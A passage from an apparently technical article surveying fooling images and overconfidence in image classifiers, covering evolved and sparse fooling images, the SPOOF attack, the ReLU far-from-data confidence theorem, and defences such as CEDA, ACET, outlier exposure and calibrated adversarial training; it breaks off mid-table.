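AlexNet's median confidence on ordinary ImageNet test photographs was 60.3%. It was 86.7% on those it classified correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. A user who rejected every image below 86.7% confidence would lose half of the correctly classified photographs and still accept pattern images for more than half of the classes.

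The classes for which fooling images were hardest to produce were mostly dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has well over a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted less on these animals because it saw so many of them. Another possible explanation they give is that softmax limits the confidence, since an image that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise "Blenheim spaniel" too. Softmax confidences must sum to 100%, so five breeds tied for the top score can have at most 20% each.

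### Why parts of an object are enough

Nguyen and colleagues favour an explanation based on AlexNet and LeNet being discriminative models. Such models estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class $y$ given an image $x$, but not the probability of $x$ itself. They divide the whole input space among their classes. LeNet, trained on 60,000 examples, assigns each of the roughly $10^{1888}$ possible 28 by 28 images with 256 grey levels to one of ten digits. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that the training examples occupy. If confidence rises with distance from the boundaries between classes, an image deep inside a region will get high confidence even when it is far from every training example.

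The images also suggest that, to fool the network, evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. The evolved "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Someone who knows the label can often see why the network assigned it. Separate runs produced different features for the same class, while within a run, three kinds of lizard ended up with similar images.

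Many of the pattern images repeat one element many times. To test whether the repetition matters, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. Confidence fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of objects should have been less confident about an endless grid of buttons. The small drop is hard to interpret because softmax compresses differences between high confidences. With two classes, a fall from 99.99% to 99% looks minor but halves the gap between the logits, from 9.2 to 4.6.

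Bendale and Boult call this problem open space risk, the risk of labelling inputs far from all known training examples. They point out that softmax does not limit this risk. Raising the top score always raises the probability of that class, however far the scores are from those of any real picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggested adding a model of the data itself, which could flag fooling images as improbable, but the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet.

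### Transfer to other networks

If the evolved images contain features typical of a class, they should also work on networks that had no part in making them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pattern images:

| Images evolved on | Tested on | Same top class | Same top class, at least 99% on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Same design, new random start | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| MNIST network | Same design, new random start | 46.0% | 27.3% |
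| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |

With 1,000 classes, two networks that picked classes independently and uniformly at random would agree on about 0.1% of images, so even 17.3% agreement is strong evidence of shared features. Extreme confidence transfers much less well: only 6.1% of the ImageNet images reached 99% confidence on both networks of the same design. When the two agreed on the class, the network used to make the image was more confident 96.6% of the time. The class label seems to depend largely on features that both networks learned, and the extreme confidence on details of one network.

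Averaging several networks did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the mean confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations the median of this mean confidence was 65.2%, and images for 231 classes had reached at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network.

### Images with almost nothing in them

A fooling image that a network classifies as a baseball still looks somewhat like one if it has red stitching. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, therefore asked whether an image with no such recognizable feature could fool a network. Their sparse fooling images have a single background colour and a few altered pixels.

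A linear classifier with two classes shows why this can work. Let $\delta_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ for the target class minus its weight for the other class. On a black canvas every pixel is 0, and without a bias term the two classes tie at 50%. Setting $k$ pixels to the maximum value of 255 gives the target class a confidence of at least $M$ if

$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \le 255 \sum_{i \in I} \delta_i$$

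where $I$ contains the $k$ pixels with the largest $\delta_i$. For a confidence of 90% the left side is 2.2, so five pixels with a weight difference of 0.0018 each are enough. Kumano and colleagues derive similar conditions for two nonlinear models and conclude that complex models are more vulnerable. The growth rates behind that conclusion assume that all the relevant weights are positive, which real networks don't satisfy.

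Their experiments used differential evolution, a search that combines existing candidates to propose new positions and colours for the altered pixels. VGG16, a network trained on CIFAR-10, assigned a black image 0% confidence for "plane". Altering five of the image's 1,024 pixels raised this to 99%, and five were also enough for each of the other nine classes. For "bird", one pixel was enough. Some starting images needed no search. For example, VGG16 classified a plain red image as a plane with 97% confidence.

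On a blue canvas, the search never raised "car" above 0%, even with 125 altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues then used a different method, with no limit on the number of altered pixels, and produced blue images that VGG16 classified as cars. On ImageNet, differential evolution with five pixels almost always failed against ResNet-50. A grey image with ten altered pixels reached 91% for "centipede", but only after a search with 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds.

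Kumano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to max pooling, a layer that keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. On MNIST, a network with max pooling was fooled at or near 100% confidence for almost every digit and canvas, while the same network without it was often not fooled on grey and white canvases. They also tested CapsNet, a design that preserves spatial relations, and its confidence on sparse images never exceeded 21%. But its mean confidence on real digits was only 20%, so the low figure is not evidence that it can distinguish sparse images from real digits.

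### SPOOF: one random pixel at a time

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the 2014 evolution experiments on newer networks and added a much simpler attack. SPOOF keeps only one image per target class and works as follows:

1. Start with a black image, in which every value is 0.
2. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour channels.
3. Draw a new value for that channel at random between 0 and 1 (full brightness).
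4. Run the network on the changed image.
5. If the probability of the target class has risen, keep the change and add one to the count of changed pixels. Otherwise discard the change.
6. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out. On ImageNet the budget is 50,000 queries per class.

Each change SPOOF makes to an image can have a small effect. Suppose the black image starts with a target probability of 0.1%, or log-odds of −6.9. At 98% the log-odds are 3.9, so the attack has to raise them by 10.8. Against ResNet-50, the typical SPOOF image has about 630 changed pixels, so each accepted change needs to add only 0.017 on average. As in the gibbon model, many small changes add up because they all move the score in the same direction. SPOOF finds the right direction by trial and error instead of from the gradient.

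The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 2014 settings allowed about 2,000 queries per class for patterns and 8,000 for raw pixels, and the extended runs allowed 50,000 for both.

| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2014 settings | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterns, extended | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Raw pixels, 2014 settings | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
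| Raw pixels, extended | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| Pixels changed by SPOOF | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

The 2025 repetition on AlexNet came close to both of the 2014 median confidence scores, 21.59% and 88.11%. With about six times as many queries, the median for raw-pixel images rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. The 2014 raw-pixel median was therefore low because the search was too short, not because AlexNet was particularly resistant to static.

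SPOOF's advantages are its speed and the small number of pixels it changes. With the same number of queries per class, it took 0.2 hours on AlexNet, compared with 1.9 hours for raw-pixel evolution and 74 hours for patterns. Its median confidence does not show that it failed for some classes. On AlexNet, SPOOF fooled the network for 89% of the classes, with a mean confidence of 75.42%. On ViT-B/16, it succeeded for every class, with a mean of 99.41%.

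ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was the easiest to fool with SPOOF, reaching a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 queries. It has no max pooling, so max pooling is not necessary for the weakness. AlexNet dates from 2012, ResNet-50 from 2015 and ViT-B/16 from 2020, though Gupta and colleagues describe the latter two as state-of-the-art. The problem persisted in networks designed after AlexNet, but three networks are too few to establish a trend, and none of them is close to the best classifiers of 2026.

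CLIP, a different kind of model released in 2021, can also be fooled. It turns images and captions into lists of numbers and scores each pair by cosine similarity, which is about 0.3 for a good match. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) started from a random image and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, always raising the score of whichever of ten captions, all titles of famous paintings, fitted worst. The finished image scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles, while the paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own. An image search that ranked results by these scores would place this image above the *Mona Lisa* for "Mona Lisa".

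Freiberger and colleagues connect this to a known gap between the regions where CLIP places images and captions. Real images never get very close to their captions, which leaves room for an unnatural image to get closer. A CLIP score measures similarity, not probability, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.

### How far from the data?

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues measured how far their images lie from the training data; they inferred it from the images' appearance. For SPOOF, the number of changed pixels allows a rough estimate. A typical ResNet-50 image has about 630 changes. Even if all of them were at full brightness, the image would be only about 6,400 from pure black in the L2 norm, on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary photograph is about 50,000 from black on average. A SPOOF image is thus roughly as far from any photograph as the black canvas is.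 The search raises the model's confidence but has little effect on the distance, which comes almost entirely from the choice of canvas.

Results on feature distance conflict. Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 15,000 of the 2014 fooling images, mixed with 50,000 ordinary test photographs and 15,000 photographs from unknown classes. Many fooling images had scores far from the average for the class the network assigned them. Over the whole set, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best confidence threshold.

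Kumano and colleagues took the features from VGG16's second-to-last layer and projected them onto the two directions in which they vary most. In this projection, the sparse images for a class lay close to real photographs of that class. They conclude that detectors based on feature distance would fail, but they did not test one, and two groups that overlap in two dimensions may still separate in the others.

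Their second way of making sparse images is stronger evidence, because it aims directly at the features. For a photograph $x_0$ and a plain canvas $b$, it looks for the change $\alpha$ that minimises

$$\frac{\|\Phi(b + \alpha) - \Phi(x_0)\|_2^2}{\|\Phi(x_0)\|_2^2} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_1$$

where $\Phi$ gives the network's internal features. The first term pulls the features towards those of the photograph, and the second keeps most of the canvas unchanged. The method produced nearly blank images with features similar to those of particular photographs. Synthetic inputs can therefore be far from the data in pixels and close in features. The 2014 images were easier to catch because their makers had optimised only the confidence.

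### Retraining with a "fooling" class

An obvious defence is to add fooling images to the training data as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a network this way, using pattern images, and then evolved new images against it.

On MNIST they repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks, including the original. The median confidence of new fooling images dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose again each time. It was still 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training data.

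On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class. Retraining didn't prevent fooling without that imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pattern images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

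The retrained network had learned to detect the generator's style. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable images from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Detecting that style helps against more pattern images, but it gives little reason to expect protection against images made another way.

Gupta and colleagues gave each of their networks an extra class with 10,000 training images. The table shows the median confidence before and after retraining:

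| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2014 settings | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Raw pixels, extended | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The defence clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against raw-pixel evolution, and even there the attack succeeded for 35% of the classes. The SPOOF figures somewhat overstate the defence's failure, because Gupta and colleagues allowed 150,000 queries against the retrained networks but only 50,000 against the originals.

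On pattern images, retraining AlexNet cut the median confidence by 76 percentage points in the 2014 study but by only 7 in the 2025 study. A likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which changes how the network weights its features but not which features it extracts. Nguyen and colleagues' training run took about ten days on a graphics processor. The 2025 result is therefore evidence against the quicker repair, but it does not show how well full retraining would protect ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16.

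Kumano and colleagues retrained VGG16 four times on sparse images with black backgrounds. Every retrained network recognised all the held-out sparse images from earlier rounds, but new attacks still succeeded 62%, 89%, 35% and 19% of the time in successive rounds. Perfect detection of old fooling images therefore did not reliably predict how well a network would resist new ones. Bendale and Boult had warned that an "other" class can cover only the unknowns that someone thought to include. When Kumano and colleagues switched from a black background to a white one, their attack on the last and most resistant network succeeded 99% of the time.

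## Random noise: a theorem about confidence far from the data, and training against it

Researchers had to search for fooling images, using the network's gradients or thousands of queries per class. Random noise needs no search, and in 2014 it fooled several classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues generated arrays of numbers from a standard normal distribution, 10,000 to test the MNIST classifiers and 1,000 to test the CIFAR-10 classifier. They counted an answer as an error if any class received a probability above 50%.

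| Classifier | Data | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, sigmoid outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Sigmoid outputs give each class a separate probability, and the ten probabilities don't have to sum to one. The second network could therefore have given every digit a low probability, but it didn't for 68% of the noise. Softmax regression, which has only one layer, also failed on most of the noise, so the problem doesn't depend on depth.

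The wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes. Of the noise arrays that fooled the maxout network, it labelled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. Of those that fooled the CIFAR-10 network, it labelled about half as frogs and none as cars, horses, ships, trucks or aeroplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues then added a single gradient step to each noise array to get a class of their choice. This succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes. Aeroplane was the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%. They concluded that the long evolutionary searches of the fooling-image experiment were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet.

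These arrays are very far from the data in pixel distance. About two thirds of the values in a standard normal distribution lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the MNIST arrays are not valid images. Their L2 norm is about 28, compared with about 9 for a typical digit. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this distance itself caused the confident predictions, because a linear model's outputs become more extreme as the input moves away from the data.

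### Why confidence approaches 100% along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) turned this idea into a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The theorem covers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These networks may also have convolutional layers, residual connections, and max or average pooling. The theorem does not cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

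The linear pieces of a ReLU network are regions with flat boundaries, and there are finitely many of them. Within one region, the logits have the form

$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + b_k$$

The theorem concerns what happens when someone takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing factor $a$. For almost every $x$, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1. The proof has four steps:

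1. The points $ax$ form a ray that starts at the all-zero input. The regions are convex, meaning that a region containing two points also contains the whole line between them. The ray therefore can't leave a region and return to it later.
2. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray changes region only finitely many times. Beyond some distance it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over another class $j$ is $a(v_k - v_j) \cdot x + b_k - b_j$. The first term grows in proportion to $a$ and the rest stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit.
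4. The softmax probability of class $k$ is one divided by one plus the sum of $e^{-\text{lead}}$ over the other classes. As every lead grows, the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1.

Step 3 works only if one class beats all the others, so the proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights $v$ in the region and excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

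Suppose there are two classes and the first leads by $0.5a - 1$ in the last region. At $a = 1$ it is behind, with a probability of 38%. The classes are tied at $a = 2$, and the first class's probability then rises to 98.2% at $a = 10$ and 99.99% at $a = 20$, although the input has only gained larger values and no new content. Temperature scaling delays this rise but can't prevent it. Dividing the logits by 2 makes the lead $0.25a - 0.5$, and the confidence still reaches 99.99% at $a = 38$. A detector that uses only the outputs can't recognise such inputs, because their outputs look like those for an easy photograph.

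An RBF network has the opposite behaviour. Hein and colleagues analyse one whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the $N$ training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|_2^2}$$

Every bump dies away with distance, so far from all the training examples every score is close to zero and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities. The second theorem says how far is far enough. With $K$ classes, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

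$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, an input at least 2.64 from every training example gets between 9% and 11% for each class. The ReLU theorem gives no such number. It guarantees that confidence becomes extreme somewhere along the ray, without saying where.

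### Putting a limit on the far-away confidence

Hein and colleagues called finding neural networks with a guarantee like the RBF one an important open problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) gave a partial answer for networks with two classes in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Their method replaces the single values that ordinary training finds for the last layer's weights with a bell curve of plausible values, and averages the predictions over that curve.

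For a given input, the logit then has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the averaged probability is approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 / 8}}\right) \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Far out along a ray, the features that enter the last layer grow in proportion to $a$, so $m$ and $s$ do too, and the fraction levels off. If $m$ and $s$ are both $0.5a$, for example, the probability never exceeds 83%. Without the averaging, it would be 99.995% at $a = 20$. At $a = 1$, the probability is 61.7% with the averaging and 62.2% without it.

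A user can add this step to a trained network. Under the approximation above, it leaves every answer unchanged, because the averaged probability crosses 50% where the original one does. If the uncertainty in the weights is small, the limit may still be close to 100%. Greater uncertainty lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on ordinary inputs.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removed this weakness by adding infinitely many ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process. The variance of the logit then grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so its standard deviation outgrows its mean. This makes the model maximally uncertain far from the data and leaves its predictions near the data the same.

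### What the range of pixel values changes

Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera can't produce an image at $a = 20$, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 uniform noise images, with values between 0 and 1, and looked for the smallest scaling factor that gave each one a confidence of 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

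| Network trained on | Median factor | Values clipped at that factor | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The third column follows from the second, since scaling by 8.1 pushes every value above 1/8.1 past the maximum. For the CIFAR-10 network, the typical clipped image is mostly white with scattered coloured specks. It is a valid image, and anyone could make it by turning up the brightness, without computing a gradient. The theorem no longer guarantees high confidence once pixels are limited to their valid range, but that limit did very little to reduce the problem for these networks.

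Networks are less confident on noise that has not been scaled up. Hein and colleagues also made noise by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast to the full valid range. Mean confidence on this noise was 0.825 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.463 for the MNIST network. The MNIST figure is far below the maxout network's confidence on Gaussian noise. The two tests also differed in network and noise texture, but the theorem suggests that the large values in the Gaussian arrays explain part of the gap.

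### Evidence that confidence falls instead

For natural inputs, a classifier's confidence usually falls with distance from the training data. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* that an ordinary ImageNet network had a mean confidence of 79.7% on ImageNet test photographs, but only 36% to 48% on five other collections of photographs.

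*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's predictions generally move towards one constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. This answer is often close to the best one a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

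To test this, Kang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, skin images, faces and product reviews, then tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks. An ImageNet network, for example, received sketches and paintings of ImageNet objects. They measured how unusual each test collection was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The classifier scores 0.5 if it can't tell the two apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the average predictions came to the constant answer. The pattern held for convolutional networks and a transformer, and for three training losses. But the score can't exceed 1, so it can't rank collections that are all perfectly separable from the training data, as most kinds of noise would be.

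Kang and colleagues attribute the constant answer to shrinking internal features. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants, called biases. Training tunes the matrices to the features of training pictures, and those features mostly lie in a small set of directions. An unfamiliar picture produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. This repeats from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, and it closely matched the constant answer.

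The cat picture has logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a confidence of 93.6%. If an unfamiliar picture produced features a tenth as large and the last layer had no biases, the logits would be 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the confidence would be 41.5%.

This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, which keeps an input's content fixed and increases its length without limit. Kang and colleagues changed the content of pictures, and their mathematical analysis assumes that every input has length at most 1. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every feature and every logit by 100. The unfamiliar picture's logits then become 40, 10 and 0, and the network's confidence is practically 100%. Enough scaling will therefore always undo the protection that shrinking features can give a classifier against strange content.

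Optimising an input can reverse the drift towards a constant prediction seen on unfamiliar images, without scaling the input. Kang and colleagues tested adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method on an MNIST network. These examples produced larger features than ordinary digits at every layer, and their predictions were farther from the constant one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the optimisation aligns the input with the network's weights, which is the opposite of what happens with an unfamiliar image.

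Their other exception, which involved no attacker, was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates moved towards the constant answer when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when impulse noise replaced scattered pixels with extreme values. The noise made the features grow and the estimated ages rise. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A network's response to noise can therefore depend on whether the noise resembles something it learned to detect.

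In the measurements of Hein and colleagues, confidence fell with distance from the training data for one network but not for another, so distance alone doesn't determine which way confidence moves. Their MNIST network's mean confidence fell roughly as the images looked less like digits, from 0.821 on handwritten letters to 0.654 on clothing, 0.492 on grey photographs and 0.463 on noise. Their CIFAR-10 network had a higher mean confidence on noise (0.825) than on CIFAR-100's photographs of other objects (0.764) or on classrooms (0.738).

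Kang and colleagues also show how to use the constant answer. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the network ignores the picture, naming any class has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As they added more noise to the photographs, the network abstained more often, although they had never trained it on noisy pictures. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so its constant answer still names a class.

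### Training on noise: CEDA and ACET

A more direct remedy is to show the network noise during training and penalise any confidence it has. Hein and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of ordinary pictures and half of noise images $Z$. The loss is

$$\text{mean of } J(x, y) \text{ over the pictures} \; + \; \text{mean of } \max_k \log p_k(Z) \text{ over the noise}$$

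where $J$ is the usual training loss and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. With ten classes, the second term is 0 when the network is certain and −2.3 when all classes have 10%, so training pushes the probabilities on noise towards equality.

No finite sample of noise covers every noise image, and confident answers may remain close to images the network has already seen. The second version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore looks for them. For each noise image it runs PGD for 40 steps to find the most confident answer within a max-norm distance of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then penalises the confidence at that point:

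$$\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)$$

This is adversarial training with noise instead of pictures and a target that favors no class instead of the correct label. Neither version trains the network on altered photographs.

The table gives the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. Hein and colleagues made the optimised noise with 200 PGD steps, five times as many as in training. They made the adversarial examples by changing each value in test photographs by at most 0.1.

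| Training | Test error | Test photographs | Noise | Optimised noise | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.87% | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CEDA | 8.87% | 0.946 | 0.100 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| ACET | 8.44% | 0.948 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.633 |

CEDA brings the confidence on noise down to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. A search that starts from the same noise still finds inputs that the network classifies with near certainty, except on MNIST, where CEDA held the confidence on optimised noise to 0.102. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this weakness in 2014, when they trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise and then fooled it by adding one gradient sign step to the noise. Retraining with a "fooling" class had a similar weakness.

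ACET also makes the high confidence that the theorem predicts far from the data harder to reach, but can't eliminate it. The median scaling factor needed to reach it rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, the share of scaled noise images with confidence above 95% fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but was still 50.2% on house numbers.

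### What carries over from noise to other inputs

ACET lowered the mean confidence on adversarial examples from 1.000 to 0.633, although the network had never trained on any. Hein and colleagues call this partly unexpected, because adversarial examples lie close to real pictures and ACET penalises confidence only far from them. A possible reason is that adversarial examples, like noise, usually lie off the data manifold.

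Despite the lower average, the ACET network's confidence distinguished adversarial examples from test photographs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.512. A threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 59% of the adversarial examples. The training had lowered confidence sharply on some adversarial examples and left it very high on others. The AUROC was 0.778 for house numbers and 0.692 for MNIST, but only 0.267 for CIFAR-100, where adversarial examples still tended to get higher confidence than real photographs.

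The benefit carried over even less to unfamiliar photographs. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764 with both plain training and ACET, and on classrooms it was 0.738 with plain training and 0.745 with ACET. On house numbers, which look less like CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 0.800 to 0.263. Training on noise thus lowered the network's confidence on distant inputs and some optimised ones, but not on photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 and show other objects.

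Outlier exposure addresses that problem by training as CEDA does, but with a large collection of real photographs in place of the noise. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, compared it with several other methods on CIFAR-10. For both outlier exposure and ACET, they used 80 million small photographs from the internet as outsiders. They then tested how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from six other kinds of input, four of photographs and two of noise. For the last column, they first optimised each outsider for high confidence within an L2 distance of 1.

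| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (L2 norm 0.5) | AUROC, outsiders as they are | AUROC, optimised outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |

Outlier exposure is the best method for out-of-distribution inputs that haven't been optimised, but it fails almost completely on optimised ones. ACET again helps with adversarial examples too, and here the evidence is stronger than a drop in confidence. Under attack, the network trained with ACET still classifies 52.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with none for the plain network. Augustin and colleagues suggest that ACET teaches the network to ignore spurious features, which then have less influence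 on real photographs too.

The benefit varies a great deal. In the same test on house numbers, the ACET network's accuracy under attack was 28.8%. Augustin and colleagues point out that the outside images were easy to recognise there because internet photographs look little like house numbers. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the outside images were photographs from the remaining ImageNet classes, and ACET reached only 6.2%, against 47.7% for adversarial training.

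### From adversarial examples back to noise

Adversarial training did not reliably lower confidence on noise. In Augustin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the plain network had an AUROC of 0.950 on uniform noise. Their own adversarially trained network had 0.832, and one published by another group had 0.461, which means that it tended to be more confident about noise than about photographs. On optimised noise, both adversarially trained networks did better than the plain one, with AUROCs of 0.620 (their own) and 0.207 (the other group's) against 0.094.

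*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) traces the problem to the labels that adversarial training uses. These labels train the network to give the correct class full confidence in every direction around an image, out to the limit of the perturbation budget, and nothing in the training makes it less confident beyond that limit.

Their alternative lowers the required confidence as the perturbation grows. The attack looks for the most confident wrong answer within the budget, and the training target for the resulting picture is a mixture of the correct label, with weight $\lambda$, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight $1 - \lambda$:

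$$\lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

At a tenth of the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.35, and with ten classes the target for the correct class is 41%. At half the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.001, so the target is nearly uniform. The network learns to lower its confidence quickly as inputs get farther from a real picture, and a user can reject inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold.

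Stutz and colleagues set each network's confidence threshold so that it accepted 99% of the ordinary test pictures it classified correctly. They optimised random noise for high confidence and measured how much of it passed the threshold. On CIFAR-10, 83.3% passed with normal training, 75.0% with adversarial training and none with the new method. With the new method, none passed on MNIST or house numbers either, although the network had never trained on noise.

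This is the reverse of ACET's carry-over, and it was more complete. The difference probably comes from what the network had to learn. Ordinary adversarial training teaches it to keep the same answer near each picture, which gives no guidance about noise. The new method teaches a rule about distance that can extend to the rest of the input space. However, it protected less well near the pictures in some cases. On CIFAR-10, under the attack used in training, its error rate after rejection was 68.4%, compared with 62.7% for adversarial training. On house numbers the new method did better, with 39.1% against 56.0%.

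In RATIO, the method in the last row of the table, Augustin and colleagues combine adversarial training on the labelled photographs with ACET on the outsiders. RATIO matched adversarial training's accuracy under attack while losing less accuracy on clean photographs, and it did slightly better than ACET on optimised outsiders. Each kind of training seems to help with the other's task.

### Training on ambiguous pictures instead

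Noise is far from the data, and using real photographs of other objects requires a large outside collection. The 2026 method of Tang and colleagues instead generates pictures that lie outside the training data but close to it. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short lists of numbers and reconstructs them, first encodes the training pictures. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, then divides a space of random points into cells, one for each encoded picture. Where neighbouring cells belong to pictures with very different codes, a small step across the boundary abruptly changes the code a point maps to. The method takes the 10% of boundaries where this change is largest, blends the codes on either side, and decodes each blend into an ambiguous picture. The classifier learns to give these pictures equal probabilities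 for all classes.

The ambiguous pictures are closer to CIFAR-10 than noise is. By the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the feature statistics of two collections of images, they score 2.45, against 7.49 for the optimised noise of ACET. Tang and colleagues retrained the older methods for comparison, and the table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks:

| Tested on | Plain | ACET | Optimal transport |
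|---|---|---|---|
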